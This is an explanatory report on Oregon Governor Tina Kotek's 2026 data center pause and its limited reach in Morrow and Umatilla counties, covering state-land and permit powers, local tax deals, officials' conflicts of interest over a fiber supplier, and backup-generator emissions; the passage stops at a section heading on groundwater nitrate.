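# Oregon Governor Tina Kotek's push against data center expansion and its reach in Eastern Oregon

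## Oregon's data centers and who controls their growth

On September 8, 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek told a rally outside the State Capitol in Salem that she supported a moratorium on new data centers in the state. The same day, she ordered state agencies to pause all unapproved requests to use or buy state property for data centers through July 1, 2027. Officials in Morrow County, about 200 miles away in Eastern Oregon, did not expect this to slow the projects planned there. Sierra (2026) reported in *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, for the public broadcaster OPB, that David Sykes, chair of the county's board of commissioners, said the state could do what it wanted with its own land but that private property was a matter for local government. The county's planner, Tamra Mabbott, did not think any of the planned data centers involved state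 land. In October, Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving air and water permits for new or expanding data centers. The City of Umatilla and neighboring Umatilla County then asked a judge to restart the permitting, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

Whether the Morrow County officials were right depends on which public body controls each part of a data center project.

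### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus of buildings full of servers that store and process data. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), a study by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, sorts Oregon's data centers into five types. Retail centers rent space to several small customers, while wholesale centers lease large blocks of space and power to a few major tenants. Telecommunications sites exchange network traffic and are usually small. A "powered shell" is a building that has electricity but not yet most of its computing equipment. Hyperscale centers are very large and run cloud services and AI.

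Definitions of a "hyperscale" data center vary. A common rule of thumb is more than 100 megawatts of electricity at once, which Ehrlich (2026), in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality*, equates to the use of about 80,000 homes. S&P Global, whose database ECOnorthwest used, has no size threshold and classifies a facility by how its owner develops and operates it. A team led by Harvard researchers used a lower threshold, an average capacity of 40 megawatts, and found 56 hyperscale facilities in Oregon. Only Virginia had more, with 142, according to OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026).

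Data centers need constant power. When the grid fails, a large one runs on batteries for about 10 minutes, and then its operators start dozens or even hundreds of diesel generators, each about the size of a train car. An air pollution regulator has a say over data centers because of these generators. Amazon's generators around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla have a combined rating of about 3,700 megawatts, according to Ehrlich.

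Servers also give off heat, and many cooling systems use water to remove it. The amount varies widely with the technology, even between sites of similar size, and good data are scarce. Most of the water seems to come through city systems, so a new data center can require a city to expand its waterworks or change its wastewater permit. In *Data Centers, Land Use, and Real Prosperity for Oregon*, a presentation for the conservation group Central Oregon LandWatch, Gordon (2026) points out that data centers also need large tracts of land, transmission lines and fiber-optic cable, and that they need all of these in one place, so few sites qualify.

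Oregon had data centers long before the current AI boom, but AI adds to their electricity demand because training and running large models takes specialized hardware that uses a lot of power. Oregon facilities that opened between 2021 and 2025 have, on average, more than three times the computing power load of those that opened between 2010 and 2015. ECOnorthwest estimates that the state's data centers used 14.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, equal to about 23% of retail sales, and that they will use 24.8 terawatt-hours by 2030. The firm starts with the rated power of the computing equipment, adjusts for how much of it is in use, adds overhead such as cooling, and converts the result to annual consumption. The share used for AI is unknown. At a legislative hearing on September 8, an Amazon manager declined to say how many of the company's Oregon data centers served generative AI.

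### Where they are, and how many

Most of Oregon's data centers are in four places. Hillsboro, a Portland suburb in Washington County, has about 40 data center buildings, many of them small. The other three are east of the Cascade mountains. Google has a data center in The Dalles, on the Columbia River. Prineville, in the high desert of Central Oregon, has about 13 hyperscale buildings, and Facebook is among the companies there. The Lower Umatilla Basin, up the Columbia from The Dalles, straddles Morrow and Umatilla counties and includes Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. It has about 45 hyperscale buildings, which Ehrlich says dwarf most others in the state. Amazon owns the largest sites.

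At the same September 8 hearing, held by a House committee on climate, energy and environment, ECOnorthwest's researchers said that Oregon has about 144 data centers, with nearly twice as many in the east as in the west, and that the fastest growth is still to come in the west (The Corvallis Advocate, *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land*, 2026). "East" here includes Prineville and The Dalles as well as the Lower Umatilla Basin. The data centers east of the Cascades cover 15.7 million square feet. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), a set of preliminary slides from July with the same title as the final study, provides the breakdown behind these numbers.

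| | Operating | Floor space (million sq. ft.) | Planned or under construction | Floor space (million sq. ft.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Oregon | 70 | 15.74 | 9 | 1.89 |
| Western Oregon | 41 | 6.32 | 23 | 5.05 |

The headline total of 144 data centers includes unfinished facilities, and its parts add up to only 143. The claim that the east has "nearly twice as many" is true only of the 111 already operating. When planned facilities are included, the east's lead shrinks to 79 against 64.

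The growth figures are 80% for the west and 12% for the east over five years. They match planned floor space divided by existing floor space, so the eastern percentage is low partly because the east already has so much. They cover only the projects in the database, and the final study does not try to predict others. Even the listed projects are uncertain. *Oregon Data Centers*, an analysis for S&P Global (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026), notes that many large planned expansions in the state have yet to show signs of construction. It forecasts that supply will grow about 7% a year over the next five years, down from 29% a year between 2020 and 2025. Still, the available evidence suggests that a halt to new building would delay more floor space around Portland than in Eastern Oregon.

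The type of facility is also changing. All 67 operating hyperscale facilities in ECOnorthwest's data are in the east, but 19 of the 32 planned facilities are wholesale centers.

Data centers matter far more to the eastern counties' finances than to Washington County's. Morrow County collected about $23 million in property tax on data centers, roughly 32% of all its property tax. Washington County collected about $21 million, or 1.2% of its total. Data center operations account for around 15% of employment in Morrow County and less than 0.1% in Washington County. A measure that slightly reduces revenue in Hillsboro could therefore severely disrupt Boardman's budget.

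Other counts of Oregon's data centers fall between ECOnorthwest's two totals. In *Data Center Overview*, Omelchuck (2026) gave the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee a figure of 123 in February. Kotek had convened the committee the month before to recommend state policy. In August, OPB (2026) reported roughly 125. The counts probably differ because the counters defined data centers differently. A total depends on whether it includes small telecommunications exchanges and half-built sites, and on whether four buildings behind one fence count as one data center or four. New construction can't explain the gap, because both figures are higher than the 111 operating facilities that ECOnorthwest reported a little later.

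Data center counts for the Lower Umatilla Basin differ depending on whether each campus or each building counts as one. Ehrlich counts 14 campuses there, with about 45 buildings. Sierra's figure of "more than 50" covers all of Morrow and Umatilla counties and seems to count buildings. ECOnorthwest's figure of 67 hyperscale facilities also seems to count buildings, since the Basin and Prineville, which has 13, already have about 58 between them.

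### Why companies came

Oregon is popular with data center companies because it has no sales tax, generous property tax incentives and relatively cheap electricity, according to News From The States. Servers are expensive and wear out or become obsolete within years, so in most states a data center's owner would, without an exemption, pay sales tax again with every replacement. Developers consider a sales tax exemption important when they choose a site, according to the Washington Department of Revenue (2025), and many states offer one.

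Oregon does have a property tax, but it has been willing to waive it. In an enterprise zone, a qualifying business pays no property tax on new investment for a set number of years, up to 15 in some rural areas. The separate Strategic Investment Program exempts part of a very large investment for 15 years in return for negotiated payments.

The region's cheap power is mostly hydropower. At its first session, in February, the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) also heard that fiber connections, undersea cables to Asia and available land had drawn operators. Hillsboro had the cables and a strong grid that utilities had built up for Intel's chip factories, though developers there now struggle to find land and wait longer for power. The Lower Umatilla Basin had power lines, water, open farmland and, in Ehrlich's phrase, "friendly local governments." Oregon's mild climate helped too,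 since cooler air makes servers cheaper to cool.

The Washington Data Center Workgroup's *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings* (2025) also lists climate, permitting timelines and time to market as siting factors. The last two suggest that even a nine-month pause could affect where a company builds, although the companies told the workgroup that the factors do not all carry the same weight.

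### Who decides what

Public bodies in Oregon share the power to approve or reject a data center, starting with cities and counties, which control land use. Hillsboro, for example, permits data centers in industrial areas with some limitations, according to *Data Centers and Hillsboro* (Dias, 2026). Local governments also negotiate many of the tax agreements. Hermiston has given Amazon 15-year tax breaks on each of two campuses and receives about $9.5 million a year in fees instead. Sykes had these local powers in mind when he said that counties should make the decision.

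But a company with local approval still needs pollution permits from the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). These permits cover generator exhaust and wastewater discharges on both private and public land. Most hyperscale data centers could not go ahead without them, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Sykes's answer in September was therefore right about the state-land order but did not cover everything the state could do. DEQ's role is normally narrow, though. It limits a campus to around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year, for instance, but Oregon has no statewide rules specifically for data center generators, apart from a faster permit for operators that mainly use cleaner ones.

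Control over electricity prices depends on who owns the utility. The Oregon Public Utility Commission sets rates for investor-owned companies such as Portland General Electric and PacifiCorp. In May 2026 it decided that Portland General Electric's data center customers should pay more (OPB, *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity*, 2026). It based that decision on the POWER Act, a 2025 law that puts very large power users in their own rate class. Consumer-owned utilities set their own rates, and one of them, the Umatilla Electric Cooperative, serves the Lower Umatilla Basin. The state's clean electricity law has a similar gap. It applies to the two big investor-owned companies, while some consumer-owned utilities have more flexibility in meeting their obligations, as the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) heard in May. The state therefore has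 the least control over power supply in the area with the largest data centers.

The legislature writes tax law, and in 2026 it passed HB 4084, which temporarily barred new data centers from standard enterprise zone tax breaks. It could also pass a statewide moratorium. Kotek's office says the state "currently lacks authority" to impose one, so her words at the rally had no legal effect on their own. Four Democratic lawmakers and two candidates plan to propose a three-year moratorium in the session that opens in January 2027, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2026).

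Lawmakers will have the Advisory Committee's advice by then. The committee sent Kotek its final report on December 2. *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (McNamara, 2026) lists the main proposals, which include halving tax incentives for future data centers, banning public bodies from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide a project's use of public resources, and creating an industry-funded state data center office. The proposals won't change the law unless someone acts on them. One of the committee's seven members, Dan Dorran, chairs the commission of Umatilla County, which is now challenging the governor's permit pause in court.

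The governor can sign or veto what the legislature passes but cannot write a moratorium into law. On her own, Kotek can manage state property and direct state agencies. Her September order relied on her control of state property, which few people seem to doubt. In October she ordered DEQ to set aside a whole class of permit applications without changing the department's rules, and the city and county argue that no governor has the authority to do that.

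## The canceled Salem land sale and the pause on state land

At a July 2 press event about higher power rates for data centers, Kotek complained that the state made things too easy for the companies. "Oregon needs to stop being a cheap date," she told reporters. She talked about water, energy and whether local communities were getting a good deal from tax breaks. When reporters asked what would have to change, she said she would wait for her Advisory Committee. VanderHart (2026), in *Oregon governor says state is a ‘cheap date’ for data centers*, noted that she offered no specifics and did not suggest a ban.

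Within ten weeks, Kotek had canceled a sale of state land to a data center developer and told every state agency to stop work on similar requests. The change began with a project in Salem, a few miles from her office.

### The Salem sale

The Oregon Legislature made it state policy, in statute, to own no more real property than official business requires and to encourage the sale or lease of the rest so that it goes onto the tax rolls. The state's broker, Cushman & Wakefield, advertised one spare 32.23-acre lot in the Mill Creek Corporate Center, an industrial park in southeast Salem. This is presumably the same "approximately 32 acres" that Kotek later withdrew.

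The buyer was Verrus, a data center developer founded by Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, a spinoff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Verrus planned three buildings and a substation on 75 acres, and the city valued the campus at $5.1 billion, according to w.media's *Verrus eyes US$ 5.1 billion data center campus in Salem, Oregon* (2026). That is equal to nearly a third of Salem's existing tax base of about $16.7 billion. The campus would have created about 75 permanent jobs.

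Salem's elected council had little say in the project. The city has allowed data centers in this type of zone since 2014, and a proposal that meets the code gets an administrative review, without a debate about whether the city wants a data center. The council also did not have to approve the three-year property tax exemption that Verrus had already obtained. The City of Salem's *Topics of Interest* (2026), a page of questions and answers about the project, also explains that residents heard of it so late because the city manager had signed a non-disclosure agreement in March 2025. Verrus released the city from the agreement on July 8, 2026, and the manager told the council and the public about the project five days later.

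Many residents were furious and protested at a council meeting in the last week of July. Councilors said the city should not sign such an agreement again. On July 30, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services, which manages state property, to terminate the sale contract. The Oregon Governor's Office, in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*, said she did this "upon learning of the proposed development." If so, a state department had agreed to sell land for a $5 billion data center without the governor's knowledge. The deal was due to close in October, according to *Oregon Governor Halts Data Center Project And Blocks Land Sale Approval* (Oladimeji, 2026), an item in an industry directory.

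In early August, the Oregon Governor's Office wrote in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that Kotek had ended the contract "last week." The Corvallis Advocate, in its report on the September rally, wrote that she had intervened in March to stop a data center on Department of Corrections land. The governor's releases rule out the March date, and the public did not yet know about the project in March 2026. The reporter may have been thinking of the non-disclosure agreement, which dates from March 2025. The broker's brochure names the Department of State Lands as the land's owner, and the mention of Corrections may come from the prison next door.

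### The developer's way around it

Verrus continued to pursue the project after Kotek canceled the land sale. On the day she announced the cancellation, Dake (2026) reported in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* that it was unclear whether she had the power to stop the project. The next day, Friday, July 31, a Verrus subsidiary called Alderstone applied to the city to build on private land in the same industrial park. The council was due to discuss a citywide moratorium the following Monday.

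w.media's *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026) reports that the new application covers three lots totaling 100.2 acres and lists two private owners, Capstone Mill Creek Logistics and Scannell Properties. It also reports that Verrus proposes two one-story buildings with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet. The private site is larger than the original 75-acre campus, of which the state's parcel made up less than half. The application values the project at $394 million, under a tenth of the city's earlier figure. The two figures probably cover different things, since the application is for a first phase and may leave out the computing equipment.

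Verrus's chief executive, Nelson Abramson, confirmed in a radio interview on August 11 that the company was going ahead in Salem and that the first phase did not include the state land. He said he still hoped to find "a path forward" with Kotek's office. Frost (2026) published the transcript in *Proposed data center in Salem stalled*. Abramson saw Verrus as a different kind of data center company. It uses batteries for backup power, while most large Oregon data centers use diesel generators, and it was offering Salem a binding agreement to pay for community projects.

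One of Abramson's weaker reassurances was about water. The interviewer cited local reporting that the campus would use up to 3 million gallons on the hottest days and 39 million gallons a year. Abramson compared this to the water use of three sit-down restaurants. Based on the annual figure, each restaurant would have to use about 36,000 gallons a day, which seems far too high.

When the state withdrew, it lost Verrus's agreement to place a conservation easement on a grove of heritage oaks on the state's parcel. The easement would have permanently restricted use of the land, even under future owners. Abramson said the company still wanted to conserve the trees, but it would have difficulty doing so on land it doesn't own. The state can still protect the oaks itself if it keeps the property.

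The project met a different obstacle on August 28, when city planners found its application incomplete. According to the city's notice, Verrus has until January 27, 2027, to supply what is missing or tell the city that it won't, and the application becomes void if it does neither (City of Salem, 2026). The application's completeness may also determine whether the city's moratorium applies to it. The city will decide both matters, and neither depends on who owns the 32 acres.

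A landowner who refuses to sell can stop a project only if the buyer has no other suitable site. This had a fairly good chance of working in Salem, because the city says very few sites there have both the acreage and the zoning for a data center. Verrus still found enough private land in the same industrial park and took one day to file the new plan. Developers should find it even easier to avoid state property in Morrow and Umatilla counties, where open farmland helped attract Amazon.

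### The September 8 directive

Kotek endorsed local moratoriums in early August. At the rally on September 8, she backed a statewide one and extended the Salem decision to all state property. She told the crowd that agencies were to stop work on land deals for new data centers "everywhere in Oregon where the state owns the land." Some attendees shouted for her to declare a state of emergency. She said the new order was as close to a moratorium as she could get with the tools she had. The Corvallis Advocate put the crowd at roughly 100 people, while Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) put it at several hundred.

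It applies to every state agency. The Oregon Governor's Office, in *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, listed the transactions that agencies must pause when they are for data center projects:

- easements and rights-of-way
- leases and rentals
- land-use permits
- sales or transfers of state-owned property

Most of these matter only to a company that wants to put a data center on state land or in a state building, but easements and rights-of-way can also matter to a company building on private land. They give someone the right to use part of another owner's land for a particular purpose, such as a power line, a water pipe or a fiber-optic cable. A company building on private land near Boardman could fall under the pause if its cable had to cross a state-owned parcel. This is the most plausible way for the directive to affect Eastern Oregon, although Morrow County's planner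 didn't think any of the projects there involved state land.

The directive covers only "unapproved" requests, so a company that already had a lease or an easement on September 8 could keep it, and a data center already on state property could keep operating. This makes the directive milder than Kotek's action in July, when she ended a contract the state had already made. She would presumably need to issue another specific instruction to end another existing contract.

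The pause lasts through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the legislature takes statewide action before then. That is a week short of ten months, though news reports have described it as roughly a year. Lawmakers convene in January and will have almost six months to pass something more permanent before the pause ends. Kotek plans to introduce her own legislation in that session, using the Advisory Committee's recommendations.

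Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, sent agency heads their instructions in a letter also dated September 8. She told them to stop work on any "pending discussions or requests" involving data center easements or the possible sale or transfer of state property, and to send her a status report by September 14. The word "discussions" makes the instruction broader than the public announcement, because a company can talk to an agency for months before formally requesting anything. Bogue also asked agencies to report cases where they were unsure whether their work was connected to a data center. This request was sensible after Salem, because developers negotiate in confidence and file through subsidiaries with unrelated names, which can leave the official handling a land deal unaware of what the buyer intends to build.

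Kotek's office described the measure as a "directive to state agencies," and Bogue's letter put it into effect. Based on the documents, it appears to have been less formal than an executive order, which is what Sierra called it. Kotek has issued executive orders on other subjects, including one in October on health care costs. The difference matters little in practice, because the governor was instructing agencies on how to handle the state's own property, and an executive order to the same effect would have given her no more control over a county commission or a private landowner.

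### What the agencies found

On the day of the announcement, nobody could say how many projects the pause would affect. A spokesman for Kotek told Willamette Week that the agencies' status reports would help the governor work that out.

The directive seems to have stopped no pending requests. By mid-October, no state agency was considering a data center on state land or property, according to information from Kotek's office in The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). This doesn't quite prove that the directive stopped nothing. The status reports had been due a month earlier, and a company could have withdrawn a request in the meantime. The information also covers only data centers on state property, so it might not count an easment for a power line to a private site. But no such request has come to light, and Kotek's office would have had good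 reason to publicize one during her reelection campaign.

The Salem sale is therefore the only deal Kotek is known to have stopped through her control of state property, and she did that almost six weeks before the directive. The directive adds a barrier to new requests. Verrus, for instance, can't expect to reopen talks about the 32 acres before July 2027 unless Kotek makes an exception. The pause doesn't affect a developer who has private land and doesn't need to cross state property.

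At the rally, Kotek contrasted Oregon with President Trump, who she said was telling communities to get out of the way of data centers. Three weeks later, OPB's *Data centers proposed on federal land in Eastern Oregon, Western states* (2026) described a proposal for a data center near Hermiston, on 100 acres of federal Bureau of Land Management land. It would be the first on federal public land in Oregon and is one of a dozen such proposals in six Western states. Kotek's directive covers only state-owned property, so it gives her no control over the lease or sale of that site.

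## Morrow and Umatilla counties: why officials expected expansion to continue

On September 10, two days after Kotek's rally, Morrow County officials told Sierra why they expected construction near Boardman to continue. Sykes, the commission chair, said private property was a local matter, and Mabbott, the planner, thought no planned data center involved state land. Neither argued that the county needed more data centers, and Sykes wouldn't say whether he was for or against them. He said companies could keep building if they followed the normal approval process.

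Jim Doherty, a rancher who used to sit on the same county commission, had gone to Salem to speak against data centers at the rally. He also doubted that the governor's order would have any effect in Morrow County.

### Checking the two reasons

The known details of the largest project support Mabbott. In March 2026, Amazon acquired nearly 1,300 acres of grazing land near Boardman that had belonged to a giant dairy operation. Johnson Economics, a Portland consulting firm, had already sent the county a land-use proposal for the site, according to GeekWire. The proposal described an "exascale" data center, a category above hyperscale, with 16 to 20 buildings of 250,000 square feet each. Amazon says its plans are not final.

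Those buildings would add 4 to 5 million square feet. ECOnorthwest's researchers counted only 1.89 million square feet planned or under construction in all of Eastern Oregon, so their database must leave out most or all of this project. If Amazon builds it in full, this one site will increase floor space in the east by 25% to 32%, compared with the 12% that the researchers' figures imply for the whole region. Eastern Oregon could then have more new space on the way than Western Oregon, where 5.05 million square feet is planned.

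Kaleb Lay, policy director of the nonprofit Oregon Rural Action, campaigns against the expansion. In a radio interview, *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon* (Hernandez, 2026), he said the project would use a gigawatt of electricity and about as much land as the city of Boardman. He counts about 20 data center campuses in the Lower Umatilla Basin that are finished, under construction or planned.

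According to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026), the California company Copia Power has proposed the data center on federal land near Hermiston, which the state-land pause doesn't cover. The company has also asked Morrow County to approve a 237-megawatt battery storage site about six miles from Irrigon.

Sykes's reason was only partly right. Counties control land use, and Morrow County has used that power in Amazon's favor. *Amazon plans another data center southwest of Tri-Cities* (Beaver, 2026) reported that the county's planning commission approved an 816,000-square-foot Amazon campus just east of the Boardman Airport in the spring. Lay says the county land Amazon bought for the exascale project was also rezoned. But several state laws applied to private land on September 10.

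Data center projects needed an air permit from the state. In a July presentation, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, DEQ manager Loyd (2026) counted 16 permitted campuses in the Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla area. Early in September, DEQ had asked for public comment on a permit for another Amazon project near Boardman, which still needed the state's approval.

HB 4084, which also applied, bars enterprise zone tax breaks until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, which could be fall 2027 or later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). The bar raised the cost of new projects but didn't forbid them. The POWER Act mattered less because the state doesn't set the Umatilla Electric Cooperative's rates.

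On September 10, no state measure blocked data centers on private land in either county. Kotek told the rally that the state-land order was what she could do "right now under Oregon law," according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). The officials therefore had good reason to expect expansion to continue, but their prediction became doubtful a month later, when Kotek told DEQ to stop approving permits.

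### Amazon's 15 years in the two counties

Local control helped Amazon because Morrow and Umatilla counties have mostly welcomed data centers. They were among the first places in Oregon to accept the industry. Amazon built its first data center in the state in 2011, according to the Portland Mercury.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, says in its *Oregon Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) that Amazon invested $54.8 billion in data center infrastructure in Eastern Oregon between 2012 and 2025. Amazon had earlier claimed $39.2 billion in investment and more than 8,000 jobs. Much of this money presumably paid for servers and other equipment made elsewhere, so the total is a poor measure of how much reached local residents and businesses.

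Amazon now claims to support 9,500 full-time-equivalent jobs in the local economy. It bases that estimate partly on IMPLAN, an economic model that uses a company's own activity to estimate how many more jobs it supports at suppliers and through workers' spending. City staff in Hermiston made a narrower estimate, that about 4,200 people work at data centers in the Lower Umatilla Basin, or about 9% of its population. This includes technicians and the contractors who guard, maintain and build the data centers. The construction jobs will last only as long as Amazon keeps building.

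Amazon withdrew about 241.5 million gallons (914 million liters) of water in Oregon in 2025 and reports using 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, which suggests that its data centers there used about 7.6 terawatt-hours of electricity. That would be more than half of the 14.0 terawatt-hours that ECOnorthwest estimated for all data centers in the state. The calculation is approximate because Amazon rounds its efficiency figure and may measure water differently for the two figures.

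Amazon got to know the people who approved its projects while it was building. In July 2023, an Amazon representative emailed Kelly Doherty to congratulate her less than a month after she became a commissioner of the Port of Morrow, the public body that runs the industrial port near Boardman. The representative offered to introduce her to two Amazon executives, Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee. Three years later, Amazon sent both executives to Salem to defend data centers before legislators, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026).

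Local governments in Morrow County gave Amazon $245 million in tax breaks between 2018 and mid-2024, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Former Oregon officials will pay $2,000 each to settle ethics complaint* (2024). The breaks mostly exempted the computers inside its data centers. In 2023 local officials agreed to another package worth around $1 billion, reportedly the largest Amazon had received at the time.

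Residents often had little chance to follow these negotiations. Lay says many local officials signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon that are still active and cover both existing and future data centers. He believes most of the Boardman City Council has signed one, though he wasn't certain. Salem residents objected to this kind of agreement in July.

### Officials with a stake in Amazon's supplier

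Three of the officials who voted for Amazon's tax breaks each owned 20% of Windwave Communications, which supplied fiber-optic connections to Amazon's data centers. They were port commissioners Marv Padberg and Jerry Healy and county commissioner Don Russell.

Oregon law requires elected officials to disclose an actual or potential conflict of interest at a public meeting. If the conflict is only potential, they may vote after disclosing it. Investigators for the Oregon Government Ethics Commission found that the three disclosed their connection to Amazon in some cases but not in several others. Windwave won 14 contracts with Amazon from 2018 to 2022, on top of five earlier ones. The commission concluded that the contracts were worth at least $250,000 to each official, although their lawyer understood that figure to mean revenue.

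In June 2024 the three, who had all left office by then, each agreed to pay $2,000 to settle the complaint. They denied wrongdoing, said the commission's guidance had been inconsistent, and said they no longer wanted to spend time and money on the matter. Commission staff had first proposed $5,000 each for Healy and Padberg and $2,500 for Russell.

Gary Neal, the port's longtime director, had also bought a 20% stake in Windwave. The commission's investigators brought a case against him too, but the commission overruled them and dismissed it (Bend Bulletin, *Oregon ethics panel dismisses case against former port director*, 2023). Neal had retired three months into the four-year period the commission could investigate.

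The state is still pursuing a separate case about how the officials came to own Windwave. A nonprofit, Inland Development Corp., sold it to the four officials and a Windwave executive in 2018 for $2.6 million. Attorney General Dan Rayfield sued in July 2025, alleging that members of the nonprofit's board arranged to sell the company to themselves at a bargain price, just before Amazon's growth made it far more valuable. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Sues Public Officials and Community Leaders* also alleges that one of the buyers, who ran the port, was directly involved in Amazon's plans to acquire land for several new data centers.

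The defendants say they wanted to keep Windwave in local hands and that everybody already knew about the data center boom. They also argue that the state approved the sale in 2018. The state replies that it only sent a letter of "no objection," after reviewing incomplete information. *Oregon AG lawsuit over Morrow County broadband deal moves forward* (Sierra, 2026) reported that a judge let the case proceed in March but told the state to make its allegations of gross negligence and intentional misconduct more specific. The judge came from Union County because every local judge had stepped aside. The state wants $6.9 million in damages or for the court to void the sale and put Windwave in a trust.

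The state has not charged Amazon, which says it acted appropriately. Government Technology reported that the company has refused to say whether it knew that the officials negotiating its tax breaks also owned its fiber provider.

These cases weaken the argument that data centers are best left to the counties. In a county of about 12,000 people, the same few residents can easily hold public office and own the businesses that serve the largest investor, and a state agency had to expose the officials' conflicts of interest. But the cases concern past officials, and they don't show that Morrow County would have turned Amazon away if no official had owned shares in Windwave. Hermiston and Umatilla welcomed the company too.

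### What the cities gained

Hermiston's finances show why a city might want another data center. Amazon pays about $9.5 million a year under its two 15-year tax agreements. It also pays franchise fees, which a city charges businesses for running cables or power lines through public rights-of-way. Hermiston collected a total of $1 million in these fees in 2024, and Ehrlich reports that the city expects $3.4 million in 2026.

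Amazon also contributed about $25 million toward water and other utilities so that Hermiston could deliver water to the company's data centers. Another $9 million helped the city build an RV park for Amazon's construction workers. Both sums paid largely for things Amazon needed, although the city may get other uses out of them. Mark Morgan, the assistant city manager, credited the company with paying for the new City Hall. City staff say each agreement is separate and none was made in exchange for something else.

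Umatilla, a town of around 2,200 households, changed even more. It has four data centers within the city limits and three more on the way, and Amazon owns all but one of them. City manager David Stockdale says Umatilla's overall budget has grown sevenfold since about 2018, when Amazon began to build more there. That budget may include money for one-time construction, so spending on everyday services may have grown less. Before Amazon's expansion, the city had gone about 25 years without a road construction project. Builders now add around 100 homes a year.

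Lay agrees that the area needs the money but thinks Amazon should simply pay its taxes, which would give the public some control over how to spend it. The $9.5 million is what Hermiston gets under the agreements. A fair comparison would need the tax Amazon would otherwise owe and some judgment about whether it would have built there without them. In Morrow County's planning file for a proposed data center on Tower Road, the *Economic Analysis Summary Memo* warns that incentive packages "can substantially change the tax generation" of these projects.

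The income has also made the towns dependent. In October, after Kotek paused permits, Umatilla's city council declared an emergency over the "threat of widespread financial loss." Resident Mary Cahill told the council she worried about how much it had been spending and wondered whether the town relied too heavily on the industry, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

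Dependence may also make critics harder to find. Ehrlich spent three 12-hour days in the area looking for someone who would talk on the record about living with data centers. She met security guards, their relatives and contractors, all of whom worried about angering a major employer.

### Diesel exhaust in a blackout

Josh Walton, who lives outside Umatilla with his wife and two teenage sons, finally agreed to talk to Ehrlich. A cornfield next to their home is now an Amazon complex of four buildings, together about the size of nine Walmart Supercenters. Its lights shine into their bedrooms at night, and on most summer days its cooling fans make a constant noise like low-flying jets.

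Walton says nobody notified the family before construction. Their property is 450 feet from the site, far enough that officials didn't have to notify them. One weakness of local control is that a family can live beside a hyperscale data center and still fall outside the county's or city's rules for notice.

Ehrlich was mainly interested in the danger from a whole cluster of data centers running backup generators in a blackout, which the family has so far been spared. DEQ's permits cover routine testing of the generators but don't estimate the emissions from such a blackout, and the state hadn't calculated them either. In *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, Ehrlich (2026) explains how she estimated them.

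She used Amazon's permits to list every generator at its 14 campuses in the Lower Umatilla Basin. Their combined rating of about 3,700 megawatts is more than 200 times the backup capacity of Oregon's only public academic hospital system. Four of the campuses use some cleaner "Tier 4" generators, which have pollution controls. She excluded these, leaving only the dirtier "Tier 2" generators.

Generators don't all run at full power in an outage, so Ehrlich gave the data to specialists at the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns for cleaner data centers, and the Uptime Institute, a consultancy for data center operators. They considered how much power the sites need, how many generators would have to start and how hard each would run. She averaged their projections and published the low-end result.

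If all 14 campuses lost power, they would release about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks driving at 25 to 50 miles per hour, and about twice as much as all the vehicles on Oregon's roads.

The estimate seems solid for what it measures, which is the nitrogen oxides that would leave the exhaust pipes. But OPB's main article compared the trucks' "diesel pollution" with the generators', and nitrogen oxides are only one part of diesel exhaust. Estimating how much people would breathe would require separate modeling that accounts for the wind, the weather and the length of the outage.

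Amazon objected to an early version of the calculation and said its own numbers were much lower, without explaining why. Ehrlich found an error in that version and corrected it. Amazon challenged the final version's scenario but not its math. A spokesperson said the scenario would require the entire Umatilla Electric Cooperative territory to lose power at once, which had never happened in the utility's 89 years.

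Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power for about an hour across the whole territory of a neighboring utility, the Oregon Trail Electric Cooperative. Such an outage is therefore possible in the region, but not necessarily likely around Boardman. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council projects that the Pacific Northwest could have more than 700 hours of potential power failures a year by 2034. Many of those failures might affect only part of a utility's territory, though, in which case fewer of Amazon's generators would start.

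Amazon says its new data centers will have only generators with pollution controls, which can cut emissions by about 90%. If it keeps that promise, further expansion would add much less to the pollution risk during a blackout than the existing campuses do. The company did not directly say whether it would replace its old generators, and stopping new construction wouldn't remove them.

Local officials had mostly left air quality to the state. "We're not air quality experts," said Morgan, whose city, Hermiston, relies on state regulators to make sure the air is safe. That reliance makes it hard for Hermiston to object in principle to the state having a say over data centers on private land. DEQ's air quality administrator, Ali Mirzakhalili, expected the combined emissions in a regional blackout to be "incredibly high."

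### Nitrate in the groundwater

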